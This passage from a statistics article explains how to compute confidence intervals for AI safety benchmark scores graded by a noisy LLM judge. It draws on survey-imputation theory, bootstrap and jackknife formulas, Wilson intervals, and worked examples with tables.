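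Bootstrapping before imputing therefore also protects against some wrong assumptions, provided the estimate is unbiased in large samples. Imputing first and bootstrapping the completed files lacks this protection. When Bartlett and Hughes used that order and put the bootstrap variances into Rubin's formula, coverage was 98.1% and 92.1%.

The bottom row of the table is von Hippel's method, from a paper that he later revised with Bartlett. Two imputations of the same bootstrap sample differ only because of imputation noise, so the differences between them measure that noise, and the statistician can subtract it. With m imputations per bootstrap sample, let MSW be the average variance among imputations of the same sample, and MSB be m times the variance of the samples' averages. Then

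variance without imputation noise = (MSB − MSW)/m.

For the 300 people and m = 2, MSW is about 0.0011S² and MSB is about 2 × 0.0050S² + 0.0011S² = 0.0111S². The formula gives 0.0050S², or S²/200. As with repeated grades, the method needs at least two imputations.

### How much noise the new draws add

Without such a subtraction, the new draws inflate the variance estimate, and they do so far more in a jackknife than in a bootstrap. Robbins, Burgette and Bauhoff (2023), in *Resampling Methods with Imputed Data*, work out by how much. Suppose a jackknife has G groups, and the statistician imputes each replicate m times and averages the results. The estimate from the replicate without group g is then

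θ̂₍g₎ = θ₍g₎ + e₍g₎,

where θ₍g₎ is the value that unlimited imputations would give and e₍g₎ is the remaining noise.

Let c² be the variance that a single imputation of the full sample adds to the estimate. A replicate contains only (G − 1)/G of the people, which raises the noise variance to Gc²/(G − 1). Averaging m imputations divides it by m, so

variance of e₍g₎ = Gc²/[(G − 1)m].

The noise terms are independent, so their squared deviations from their average sum to about G − 1 times their variance, or Gc²/m. The delete-a-group formula multiplies this by (G − 1)/G, which leaves (G − 1)c²/m. In a bootstrap, each replicate is as large as the original sample, so its noise variance is c²/m, and the formula does not scale it up. If V is the variance of the estimate with unlimited imputations, then

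jackknife estimate ≈ V + (G − 1)c²/m,

bootstrap estimate ≈ V + c²/m.

The jackknife's scaling compensates for the overlap between replicates. New draws are independent across replicates, so their spread needs no scaling, but the formula multiplies it anyway. The resulting error grows with the number of groups. In the 300-person example, c² is 0.0011S². With 25 groups and one imputation per replicate, the jackknife estimate is 0.0050S² + 24 × 0.0011S², or about 0.032S², and the standard error is 2.5 times too large. Leaving out one person at a time would add 299c².

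Robbins and colleagues checked the theory on 2,000 simulated surveys. Each combined a random sample with a convenience sample, made up of people who had not been chosen at random, and used weights to correct for the difference. The outcome was a yes-or-no answer, missing for about 33% of people, and a logistic regression supplied the imputations. Robbins and colleagues either imputed every replicate afresh or made m imputations once and reused them in all replicates. Nominal 95% intervals had these coverages:

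| Method | Imputations (m) | Redrawn in each replicate | Reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife, 25 groups | 1 | 100.0% | 78.8% |
| Jackknife, 25 groups | 5 | 98.7% | 76.3% |
| Jackknife, 25 groups | 25 | 95.6% | 76.2% |
| Jackknife, 25 groups | 200 | 94.0% | 76.3% |
| Bootstrap, 25 samples | 5 | 92.8% | 76.2% |
| Bootstrap, 250 samples | 1 | 96.6% | 79.8% |
| Bootstrap, 250 samples | 5 | 94.9% | 77.6% |
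| Bootstrap, 250 samples | 50 | 94.5% | 77.4% |

With 2,000 runs, an estimated coverage near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The bootstrap with one imputation therefore covers too often, at 96.6%, while 94.9% is within simulation error of the 95% target.

Confidence intervals computed from reused imputations covered the true value only about 75 to 80% of the time in every setting, and coverage was slightly higher with one imputation than with many. In the 300-person example, coverage also fell, from 85% to 81%, when each missing answer was filled with the respondents' mean, which is nearly the same as averaging many stored imputations.

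### One imputation per replicate or many

Robbins and colleagues say that their results contradict earlier advice to impute each replicate only once, including advice in a standard textbook by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin. For the bootstrap, most of the disagreement arises because the conflicting recommendations concern intervals for different estimates.

If the reported estimate averages M imputations of the full sample, its variance is V + c²/M. A bootstrap with m imputations per replicate estimates V + c²/m. The two are equal when m equals M, as they do under Shao and Sitter's rule of treating the replicates the same way as the original data. A survey that publishes an estimate from a single imputation should therefore impute each bootstrap sample once, so that the replicates have the same amount of imputation noise as the published estimate.

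Robbins and colleagues report a different estimate, the average over all replicates. With 250 bootstrap samples and m = 1, it averages 250 imputations, which removes almost all the imputation noise, but the interval still includes the full c². Their figures fit this explanation. The estimate's typical error was 0.0238 with a single stored imputation and 0.0216 with redrawn ones. An interval wide enough for the first is about 10% too wide for the second, so its coverage should be about 97%, close to the 96.6% they found.

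Bartlett and Hughes found the same excess in simulated clinical trials. The percentile interval covered the true value 97.6% of the time with one imputation per bootstrap sample, and 94.2% with ten. A percentile interval is centred roughly on the average of the replicates. Averaging removes most of the imputation noise from the centre, but the noise still widens the interval. Bartlett and Hughes point out that an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the singly imputed estimate avoids this problem. It is just as wide, but its centre still contains the imputation noise, so the extra width is needed.

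The disagreement remains for the jackknife. Its estimate, V + (G − 1)c²/m, equals V + c²/M only if m is (G − 1)M. With 25 groups, even a singly imputed estimate needs 24 new imputations in every replicate. The next table applies these formulas to the 300 people, using intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the reported estimate. The coverages do not account for chance error in the variance estimate.

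| Imputations in each replicate | Estimated variance | Coverage if the estimate uses one imputation | Coverage if it averages many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, 1 | 0.0061S² | 95% | 97% |
| Bootstrap, many | 0.0050S² | 92% | 95% |
| Jackknife with 25 groups, 1 | 0.0317S² | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Jackknife with 25 groups, 24 | 0.0061S² | 95% | 97% |

Robbins and colleagues are therefore right that a jackknife with one new random imputation per replicate fails, whichever estimate the survey reports. They list Rao and Shao among those who recommend a single imputation per replicate, but Rao and Shao's 1992 method shifts the stored values instead of drawing new ones. It therefore avoids the excess of (G − 1)c²/m, which comes from new draws. For the singly imputed average of the 300 people, shifting one set of imputations gives the correct 0.0061S².

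## Computing the interval from stored grades

Bootstrap and jackknife replicates can reuse the stored grades if the interval is meant to generalize to all prompts of a kind and one fixed judge grades each response separately. Each item and its grades then form one independent unit. The item averages vary both because the items differ and because the judge is noisy, so their spread already includes the judge noise.

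### Why the spread of the item averages is enough

Let ȳᵢ be the average of item i's m grades, and ȳ the average over all n items, which is the score. Across randomly drawn items, ȳᵢ has mean μ, the share of all such prompts that this judge would mark harmful, and its variance, as before, is

σ² = τ² + ω²/m.

The analyst does not know σ², but can compute the sample variance of the item averages, s² = Σ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)²/(n − 1). To see what s² estimates, rewrite the sum in terms of deviations from μ:

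Σ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ (ȳᵢ − μ)² − n(ȳ − μ)².

Each of the n terms in the sum on the right has an expected value of σ². Because ȳ averages n independent values, the expected value of (ȳ − μ)² is σ²/n, so the last term comes to σ². The right-hand side therefore has an expected value of (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n − 1 gives

expected value of s² = τ² + ω²/m.

So s²/n is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the score. The delete-one jackknife gives exactly this value and the bootstrap gives almost the same one. Neither method requires an estimate of how much of the spread comes from the judge.

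In the 400-item example, judge noise appears as scatter in the item averages. With five grades per item, about 50 of the 80 coin-toss items will average 0.4 or 0.6, about 25 will average 0.2 or 0.8, and about 5 will average 0 or 1. If every item's average equaled pᵢ, all 80 would average 0.5, and the variance of the item averages would be τ², or 0.11. The scatter around 0.5 raises the variance to 0.12, which is τ² + ω²/5.

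With one grade per item, each grade is 1 with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ), or 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, regardless of how much of it comes from the items and how much from the judge. A perfectly consistent judge that marks 80 of the 400 items harmful therefore gives the same interval as the noisy judge in the example. The analyst needs to tell these two judges apart when the items are fixed, but not when they are sampled.

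For the same reason, a steadier judge does not always give a narrower interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a model answering true-or-false questions, with its probability of being correct spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the noise in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the 400-item example, suppose temperature 0 gave half of the coin-toss items a constant grade of 1 and the other half a constant 0. This would remove the judge noise but raise τ² from 0.11 to 0.16, so the standard error would be 0.0200, the same as with one grade at temperature 1.

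The judge's randomness shows up in the differences between items' stored grades, so a replicate can reuse those grades. Item 4 keeps its stored grade of 1 whenever a replicate includes it, even though a new draw could have been 0. But about 40 of the 80 coin-toss items have a stored grade of 1 and about 40 have a 0, and each replicate draws a different mix of them. The replicate scores therefore vary about as much as they would if someone collected and graded new items.

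### What is different about imputed answers

The proof relies on independence when it takes the variance of ȳ to be σ²/n. Imputed survey answers are not independent, because they are correlated with the real answers and with each other. A judge that sees one response at a time creates no such correlation. Item i's grade depends only on item i and on a random draw that no other item shares, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances.

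Leaving out a judged item in a jackknife doesn't change the other grades, so there is no need to shift or redraw them. Imputed answers are different because leaving out a respondent changes what they should be.

Shao and Sitter's rule, to impute each bootstrap data set in the same way as the original, does not require new grades in each replicate. The original study could have drawn each prompt, collected the response and had it graded before drawing the next prompt, so drawing a complete row from the data imitates all three steps at once. Hot-deck imputation, however, cannot be done one person at a time, because it needs the other respondents' answers first.

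Items that a server processes in the same batch share the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. This order can change individual grades, but there is no obvious reason why it should push the grades in a batch in the same direction, as a covariance would require.

### The same rule in two-stage surveys

Survey statisticians use the same argument when they sample in stages. For a national survey, they might draw counties at random and then interview some of the households in each. A county's estimated total is uncertain because they interview only some of its households, much as an item's average is uncertain because the judge grades it only a few times.

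All the people finally interviewed in one county form an "ultimate cluster". West explains in *Accounting for Multi-stage Sample Designs in Complex Sample Variance Estimation* that if the survey draws counties with replacement, an unbiased variance estimate requires only the estimated county totals, no matter how many further stages of sampling produced them.

Chauvet (2015), in *Coupling methods for multistage sampling*, splits the variance of the estimate into a part from differences between the first-stage units and a part from the uncertainty within them, but estimates the variance using only the spread of the estimated unit totals. With items as units and grades as the sample within each item, the variance of an average is (τ² + ω²/m)/n, and s²/n estimates it.

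Most surveys draw counties without replacement from a limited number. If f is the share of all units that the sample includes, the variance becomes

variance of the score = [(1 − f)τ² + ω²/m] / n.

*Finite-population inference for cross-fitted estimators of treatment contrasts in stratified multistage surveys* (2026) also splits the variance into a between-unit part that shrinks as f grows and a within-unit part that does not. For a benchmark, if the population of possible prompts is practically unlimited, f is 0 and the stored-grade formula applies. If the 400 items are the whole population, f is 1 and only the fixed-item variance ω²/(nm) remains. A developer might also choose a target between these two by drawing 400 prompts at random from a list of 1,000 and making a claim about that list alone. Then f is 0.4, and with five grades per item the standard error is 0.0138, so the stored-grade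 value of 0.0173 is too large.

When f is small, ignoring it barely changes the standard error. West estimated the share of women who had ever married from 7,356 interviews in the US National Survey of Family Growth. The standard error was 0.0126088 whether the software used both stages of sampling or only the first. When West assumed that the survey had drawn 1% of the first-stage units, the standard error fell to 0.0126059.

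Chauvet also proved that the bootstrap works for smooth functions of totals, such as ratios, when f is close to zero. He tested it on simulated populations of 2,000 units with about 40 members each, using samples of 20 to 200 units and five or ten members of each unit. The bootstrap resampled whole units with their stored estimates, without drawing new members. For ratios and correlation coefficients, its variance estimates were off by at most 4% on average, and nominal 95% intervals missed the true value in 3.4% to 7.8% of samples. For totals, the variance estimates were 6% to 10% too high when the sample included 200 of the 2,000 units, as the formula predicts for f = 0.1.

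### The steps

1. Make a table with one row per item, containing the prompt, the response and all m grades. A benchmark of 400 items with five grades each has 400 rows.
2. Average the grades in each row.
3. Give related items a common group label. Examples are several jailbreak versions of one request, translations of one question, or several responses to one prompt.
4. Draw rows at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. If there are groups, draw whole groups instead, as many as the original has. Each row keeps its stored grades.
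5. Recompute the score with the same rule that produced the published one.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a few thousand times. Either take 1.96 standard deviations of the replicate scores on each side of the published score, or take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicate scores.

If the benchmark's design fixes the number of prompts in each hazard category, step 4 should draw prompts separately within each category, so that every replicate has the same number of prompts per category as the benchmark.

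For a plain average, a formula can replace steps 4 to 6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers the bootstrap unnecessary there unless the sampling scheme is complicated. Without groups, the variance is s²/n. With G groups, let E_g be the sum of (ȳᵢ − ȳ)/n over the items in group g. Then

variance of the score = [G/(G − 1)] Σ E_g².

This is the ultimate-cluster formula for a sample without categories. *svylearn* (2026), which describes software for machine learning on survey data, uses it to compute a confidence interval for the average error of a model with fixed predictions. If every group contains one item, the formula reduces to s²/n.

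Grouping among related items can affect the standard error more than judge noise does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when each question was treated as a separate draw and 1.34 when each passage was. For RACE-H, a similar test with about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Suppose the 400 safety items are 100 requests, each in four jailbreak templates, and the average grades of any two versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the standard error with five grades per item is 0.0274 instead of 0.0173.

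With few groups, the multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. *svylearn* takes the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variance. For 20 groups, the multiplier is 2.09.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) applied this kind of resampling to judges in *JudgeSense*. They used 880 items to test whether 25 judges changed their verdicts when the grading instructions were reworded. In the comparisons between two candidates, each item appeared in both orders, and the judge also graded it again with identical instructions. They computed the intervals from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of whole items with their stored verdicts. They warn against resampling individual rows, which would understate the uncertainty in the same way as pooling every run. Their software has no default resampling unit, so users must specify one.

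The mistake is easy to make because evaluation software often saves one row per grade. Bootstrapping those 2,000 rows gives the pooled standard error of 0.0089 instead of 0.0173, and a nominal 95% interval would then contain the true rate only about 69% of the time.

Some bootstraps draw items and then resample the stored grades within each one. This counts the judge noise twice, because the spread of the item averages already includes it. The second step adds [(m − 1)/m] × ω²/m to the variance per item. In the example, that variance rises from 0.12 to 0.128, and the standard error rises from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

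*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) recommends an interval with the same small excess. Its formula correctly splits the variance into a part between prompts and a part within them. But it uses the variance of the observed averages for the part between prompts. That variance already includes noise from within prompts, so adding the part within prompts counts that noise twice. The excess is negligible with the 50 generations per prompt used in the paper's experiments.

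### Comparing two models

When two models respond to the same prompts, each row should contain the prompt, both responses and all the grades for both. The analyst computes the difference dᵢ between the two models' average grades on prompt i and treats these differences like item averages. The variance of the overall difference is the sample variance of the dᵢ divided by n. Each bootstrap replicate draws whole rows, which keeps both models' results on a prompt together.

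If C is the covariance between the two models' values of pᵢ, the variance is

variance of the difference = [τ_A² + τ_B² − 2C + (ω_A² + ω_B²)/m] / n.

Suppose both models have the τ² of 0.11 and ω² of 0.05 from the example, and their values of pᵢ have a correlation of 0.5, so that C is 0.055. The paired analysis gives these standard errors for the difference:

| Grades per response | Unpaired | Paired |
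|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0283 | 0.0229 |
| 5 | 0.0245 | 0.0180 |

With five grades per response, the models must differ by 4.8 percentage points to be distinguishable in the unpaired analysis and by 3.5 in the paired one. Pairing doesn't remove any judge noise, because each response's grades are drawn separately. With one grade per response, judge noise therefore accounts for 48% of the paired variance, compared with 31% of the variance of a single model's score.

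Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. The gap between two models must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired analysis, and 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Automatic tests grade the programs, so the noise comes from the models' answers rather than from a judge.

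### Majority verdicts and other scores

Some benchmarks take a majority vote among an item's grades instead of averaging them. For these, only step 2 changes, and the recipe still works because each item's verdict depends only on that item and its own draws.

Wang points out that majority voting can change the expected score, and so the quantity being estimated, whereas averaging leaves it unchanged. If the judge marks an item harmful 30% of the time, the item's average grade has an expected value of 0.30, but a majority of five grades marks it harmful only 16% of the time. If the 80 uncertain items in the example had a pᵢ of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the expected score would be 16.0% with averages, 13.3% with a majority of five and 12.0% with a majority of nine. A majority score should therefore be published with the number of grades per item.

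Voting can also waste the extra grades. When an item's pᵢ is exactly 0.5, the majority of five grades is as random as a single grade. In the original example, taking the majority of five grades per item gives a standard error of 0.0200, the same as using one grade, whereas averaging the five gives 0.0173.

The recipe also covers severity scales from 1 to 5, ratios of two harm rates, and scores that weight some items more heavily. In each replicate, the analyst recomputes the whole statistic from the stored grades. *svylearn* similarly holds a model's predictions fixed and recomputes measures of how well it ranks cases in each replicate. For a median, the bootstrap is better than the jackknife, which is unreliable because leaving out one item at a time can move the median only to a few neighbouring values.

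Extremes, such as the harm rate in the worst of twelve hazard categories, need more care. The highest of twelve noisy rates tends to overestimate the true highest rate. Resampling adds more noise before the highest is picked again, so the replicates tend to exceed even the published figure.

### When any of ten attempts counts

An interval describes random variation around the scoring procedure's average result, so if the procedure is biased, the interval is centred on the wrong value. This bias matters most for benchmarks that try each prompt several times and count it as a failure if the judge marks any response harmful.

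Suppose the model gives ten safe responses to each prompt, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe responses harmful, independently each time. The probability that all ten pass is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the benchmark will count about 18% of prompts as leading to harmful output when none did. Averaging the ten grades would have given 2%.

Resampling whole prompts measures the random variation in this score correctly. The interval is about 18.3 ± 3.8% for 400 prompts and 18.3 ± 0.4% for 40,000, so adding prompts narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

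The judge's errors may not be independent. If it always flags the same stock phrase, and the model uses that phrase in all ten responses to certain prompts, the errors will be concentrated on those prompts, and the false-alarm rate per prompt could be anywhere between 2% and 18%. Telling which of the flagged prompts are false alarms requires human labels for a sample of the responses, in addition to the stored grades.

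Resampling the attempts within a prompt would add another error. If the judge flagged one attempt out of ten, a resample of those ten would miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, so the prompt would count as safe in about 35% of the replicates. The replicate scores would therefore be too low on average.

### Small benchmarks and rare harm

Even if the variance estimate is right on average, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score still assumes that the score is roughly normally distributed and that the estimated variance is close to the true one. Both assumptions can fail when a benchmark has few items or few harmful grades.

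Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many kinds of interval for a Python package called evalstats. The simulated yes-or-no scores had true rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and checked whether the intervals contained the full benchmark's score. Nominal 95% intervals had these coverages:

| Interval and data | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
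|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, simulated | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Textbook formula, simulated | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Wilson, simulated | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Bootstrap, real benchmarks | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Wilson, real benchmarks | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

The bootstrap does no better than the textbook formula, so resampling does not fix the problem of a small sample. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. The shortfall is smaller on the real benchmarks than in the simulations, probably because the simulations include many rates close to 0% or 100%. A safety benchmark on which the model rarely misbehaves is more like those extreme cases.

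Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached a similar result in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. They drew true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They also found that, on small data sets, intervals adjusted for groups of related questions contained the true value less often than intended.

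Their title warns against the normal approximation with fewer than "a few hundred" data points, but for rare harm the number of harmful grades matters more than the number of items. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the benchmark has 400 items with one grade each. The expected number of harmful grades is two, and there is a 13% chance (0.995⁴⁰⁰) of getting none. In that case, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 0% to 0%, and every bootstrap replicate also scores 0%. As a result, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only about 86% of the time.

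The Wilson interval, which Arawjo and Bowyer and colleagues both recommend for such scores, avoids this. The textbook formula computes the standard error from the observed rate p̂, which is why it collapses at zero. The Wilson interval asks which true rates p could plausibly have produced the data and computes the standard error from each candidate. It includes every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n].

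If p̂ is 0, the largest such p satisfies p² = 1.96² p(1 − p)/n, which gives

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²).

With no harmful grades in 400, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 3.84/403.84, or about 0.95%. With none in 50, the limit is 7.1%, and with none in 2,000 it is 0.19%. The Wilson interval also works better than the textbook interval when only a few grades are harmful. With two in 400, it runs from 0.14% to 1.80%, while the textbook interval runs from −0.19% to 1.19%, which includes impossible negative rates.

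Bowyer and colleagues consider a Bayesian interval from a beta distribution a good alternative. It first treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k harmful grades in n items, the rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval runs from that distribution's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. For 0 harmful grades in 400 items, the upper limit is 0.92%.

Both intervals work with stored grades from a noisy judge if each item has one grade and the items are independent. The methods assume only that each grade is 1 with probability μ, which holds under these conditions. The limits apply to the rate of harmful grades, not the rate of harmful responses. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, an upper limit of 0.95% on harmful grades corresponds to an upper limit of about 1.9% on harmful responses.

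Small paired comparisons need a different interval. Suppose models A and B each respond to the same 50 prompts. The judge marks A's response harmful but not B's on four prompts, and gives both models the same grade on the other 46. The textbook interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so model A appears significantly worse because of just four prompts. The bootstrap interval runs from 2 to 16 points and leads to the same conclusion.

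Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval instead. It adds one imaginary prompt on which only A is harmful and one on which only B is, then applies the usual formula to the resulting 52 prompts. The interval is −1.3 to 16.7 points, which includes zero, so there may be no difference. In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no scores, the bootstrap's coverage was 62.9% with 15 items and 88.6% with 100, whereas Bonett–Price's was 99.2% and 96.7%. The Bonett–Price interval is somewhat too wide for very small samples, but its coverage was at least 90% in every scenario.

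There is less evidence about small benchmarks with several grades per item, because Arawjo's published simulations use a single run for each item. The closest tested case is a continuous score between 0 and 1, for which Arawjo recommends a t-interval on the log-odds scale, converted back to a percentage. That interval's coverage was between 95.0% and 95.4% at every sample size from 15 to 100, while the bootstrap's rose from 86.2% to 94.0%. Averages of five grades can take only six values, so these figures may not apply exactly.

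Another option is the Wilson interval with an effective number of items, which is the number of singly graded items that would give the same variance. This number is ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(s²/n). In the 400-item example with five grades, it is 0.16/0.0003, or about 533, and the interval runs from 16.8% to 23.6%. When every grade is 0, s² is also 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The safe choice is then the actual number of items, 400. Using all 2,000 grades instead would lower the upper limit from 0.95% to 0.19%, as if the developer had tested 2,000 different prompts.

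## What goes wrong when grades are redrawn

When one fixed judge grades each item separately, the stored grades already give the right interval for prompts of the same kind. Redrawing the grades in every bootstrap replicate takes hundreds of thousands of judge calls and doesn't improve the interval. In a jackknife, it can make the interval eleven times too wide. Redrawing may still seem more careful, because survey statisticians insist on it for imputed answers.

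The calculations below use the 400-item benchmark with one grade per item. The between-item variance τ² is 0.11 and the judge noise ω² is 0.05, so the correct standard error is √(0.16/400) = 0.0200.

### New grades in a bootstrap

Suppose the software sends an item back to the judge each time it appears in a replicate, so an item that appears three times gets three new grades. For each of the 400 places in the replicate, the software picks an item at random and the judge grades it afresh. The pᵢ of the chosen item has a variance of about τ², and the new grade scatters around pᵢ with an average variance of ω². The 400 places are independent, so

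bootstrap variance, new grade for every appearance ≈ (τ² + ω²)/n = 0.0004.

The standard error is correct at 0.0200, the same as with stored grades. But 1,000 replicates need 400,000 new grades, compared with 400 for the published score.

Two precautions from imputation also apply here. The interval should extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the published score, because a nominal 95% percentile interval would contain the true rate about 98% of the time. The analyst must also measure the replicates' spread around their own average, because measuring it from the published score raises the standard error to 0.0229.

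Another version needs fewer grades because it regrades each distinct item once per replicate and copies the new grade to every appearance. A replicate of 400 items contains about 253 distinct ones on average, so 1,000 replicates need about 253,000 grades. Software that removes duplicate requests before calling the judge would do this. Copies of an item would also share a grade if an analyst regraded the whole benchmark for each replicate and then resampled the results.

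This version counts the judge noise twice. If item i appears Nᵢ times, its new grade enters the sum Nᵢ times, which contributes a noise variance of Nᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of Nᵢ² is its variance plus its squared mean, or about 1 + 1 = 2. One half of that comes from the changing number of appearances, which also varies when the grades are stored. The other half comes from the change in the grade itself. The result is

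bootstrap variance, one shared regrading ≈ (τ² + 2ω²)/n = 0.000525,

and the standard error is 0.0229. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate about 97.5% of the time.

### New grades in a jackknife

The error is far larger in a jackknife than in a bootstrap because jackknife replicates normally differ very little. Suppose 80 of the 400 stored grades are 1 and the rest are 0. Leaving out a 1 gives a score of 79/399, or 19.80%, and leaving out a 0 gives 80/399, or 20.05%, so the 400 replicate scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. If the judge regrades the remaining 399 items each time, and judge noise gives each grade an average variance of 0.05, that noise alone gives the replicate scores a standard deviation of √(0.05/399), or 1.1 points. The jackknife formula treats this variation as if it came from leaving out different items.

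The general result follows from the formula that Robbins and colleagues derived for imputation, with ω²/n as the variance added by a single draw. If each replicate leaves out one item and draws m new grades for each of the others, the formula gives

delete-one jackknife variance with redrawing = τ²/n + (n − 1)ω²/(nm).

With one grade per item, this is 0.000275 + 0.049875 = 0.05015. The standard error is 0.224, and the 95% interval is 20 ± 44 percentage points instead of 20 ± 3.9. A larger benchmark doesn't fix this, because the noise term approaches ω²/m as n grows. With 40,000 items, the standard error would still be about 0.224, but the correct value would be 0.0020.

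With G groups, the same formula gives

delete-a-group jackknife variance with redrawing = τ²/n + (G − 1)ω²/(nm),

which comes to 0.00265 for twenty groups with one grade per item, so the standard error is 0.0515.

| Procedure, one grade per item | Expected variance | Standard error | New grades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored grades, bootstrap or jackknife | (τ² + ω²)/n | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Bootstrap, new grade for every appearance | (τ² + ω²)/n | 0.0200 | 400,000 |
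| Bootstrap, one regrading shared by repeats | (τ² + 2ω²)/n | 0.0229 | about 253,000 |
| Twenty-group jackknife, redrawn | (τ² + 19ω²)/n | 0.0515 | 7,600 |
| Delete-one jackknife, redrawn | (τ² + 399ω²)/n | 0.224 | 159,600 |

The bootstrap rows assume 1,000 replicates and leave out the small factor (n − 1)/n.

An interval that is too wide can hide a real change in safety. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model on separate sets of 400 prompts. With the correct standard errors, a difference of about 5.5 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With the twenty-group redrawn jackknife, the difference must be about 14 points, so a rise in the harm rate from 20% to 30% would not be significant.

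### What it takes to rescue the jackknife

Drawing more grades in each replicate shrinks the noise term. To hold it to 5% of the between-item part, τ²/n, the number of draws per item in every replicate must be at least

m = 20(G − 1)ω²/τ²,

with G = n for the delete-one jackknife. For the 400-item benchmark, this is about 3,630 draws with delete-one and 173 with twenty groups. Twenty groups would need about 1.3 million judge calls in all, and delete-one about 580 million.

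Even that would give the wrong standard error for a score graded once per item. As m grows, the estimate approaches √(τ²/n) = 0.0166, the standard error of a score with unlimited grades per item. The published score has one grade per item and a standard error of 0.0200. A 95% interval based on 0.0166 would contain the true rate only about 90% of the time.

The right number of draws per item lies in between. As with imputation, it is m = (G − 1)M for a score that averages M grades per item. With M = 1, a jackknife with twenty replicates needs 19 draws per item in each replicate, or 144,400 calls in total. The delete-one jackknife needs 399 draws per item in each replicate, or about 64 million calls. The jackknife with stored grades gives the same standard error without any new calls.

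### Matching the replicates to the reported score

Each replicate should repeat the procedure that produced the published score, including the number of grades averaged for each item. A bootstrap that redraws grades every time an item appears should therefore draw as many for each appearance as the published score used for each item. If the published score uses one grade per item but each replicate averages five new ones, the estimated standard error is 0.0173 instead of 0.0200, and a nominal 95% interval has about 91% coverage. If the published score averages five grades per item but each replicate draws only one, the interval is too wide and has about 97.6% coverage.

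Ayyagari corrected a mistake of this kind. Ayyagari wanted to measure how precise an ordinary leaderboard is when a judge compares each model's answer with a reference answer only once, but had ten stored verdicts for every comparison. An early version resampled prompts and averaged the ten verdicts, which reduced the judge noise about tenfold and understated its effect. The final version draws one of the ten verdicts at random for each resampled prompt.

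This works without new judge calls. With m stored grades per item, the variance of the item averages is τ² + ω²/m. Picking one grade at random adds the variance within items, which averages [(m − 1)/m]ω². The total is τ² + ω², the variance for a single grade. In the 400-item example with five stored grades, the total is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

Ayyagari also separated the two sources of uncertainty by resampling only the prompts, only the verdicts, or both. The test was whether neighbouring models on a ten-model leaderboard kept their order in at least 95% of 20,000 resamples. These are the numbers of neighbouring pairs, out of nine, that failed:

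| Benchmark and judge | Prompts only | Verdicts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

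Judge noise alone could make up to four pairs indistinguishable, but the choice of prompts already did this to most of them. Adding judge noise to prompt sampling changed the number of indistinguishable pairs in only one of the seven rows. The redrawn jackknife makes judge noise the main source of uncertainty, so it would badly misrepresent these leaderboards.

### Resampling stored grades within items

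The bootstrap that draws items and then resamples the stored grades within each one is called the nested or hierarchical bootstrap. It needs no new judge calls but counts some of the judge noise twice. For the 400-item example, the size of the error depends on the number of grades per item:

| Grades per item | Whole items with stored grades | Nested bootstrap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | none |
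| 2 | 0.0184 | 0.0192 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.0173 | 0.0179 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.0170 | 0.0173 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.4% |

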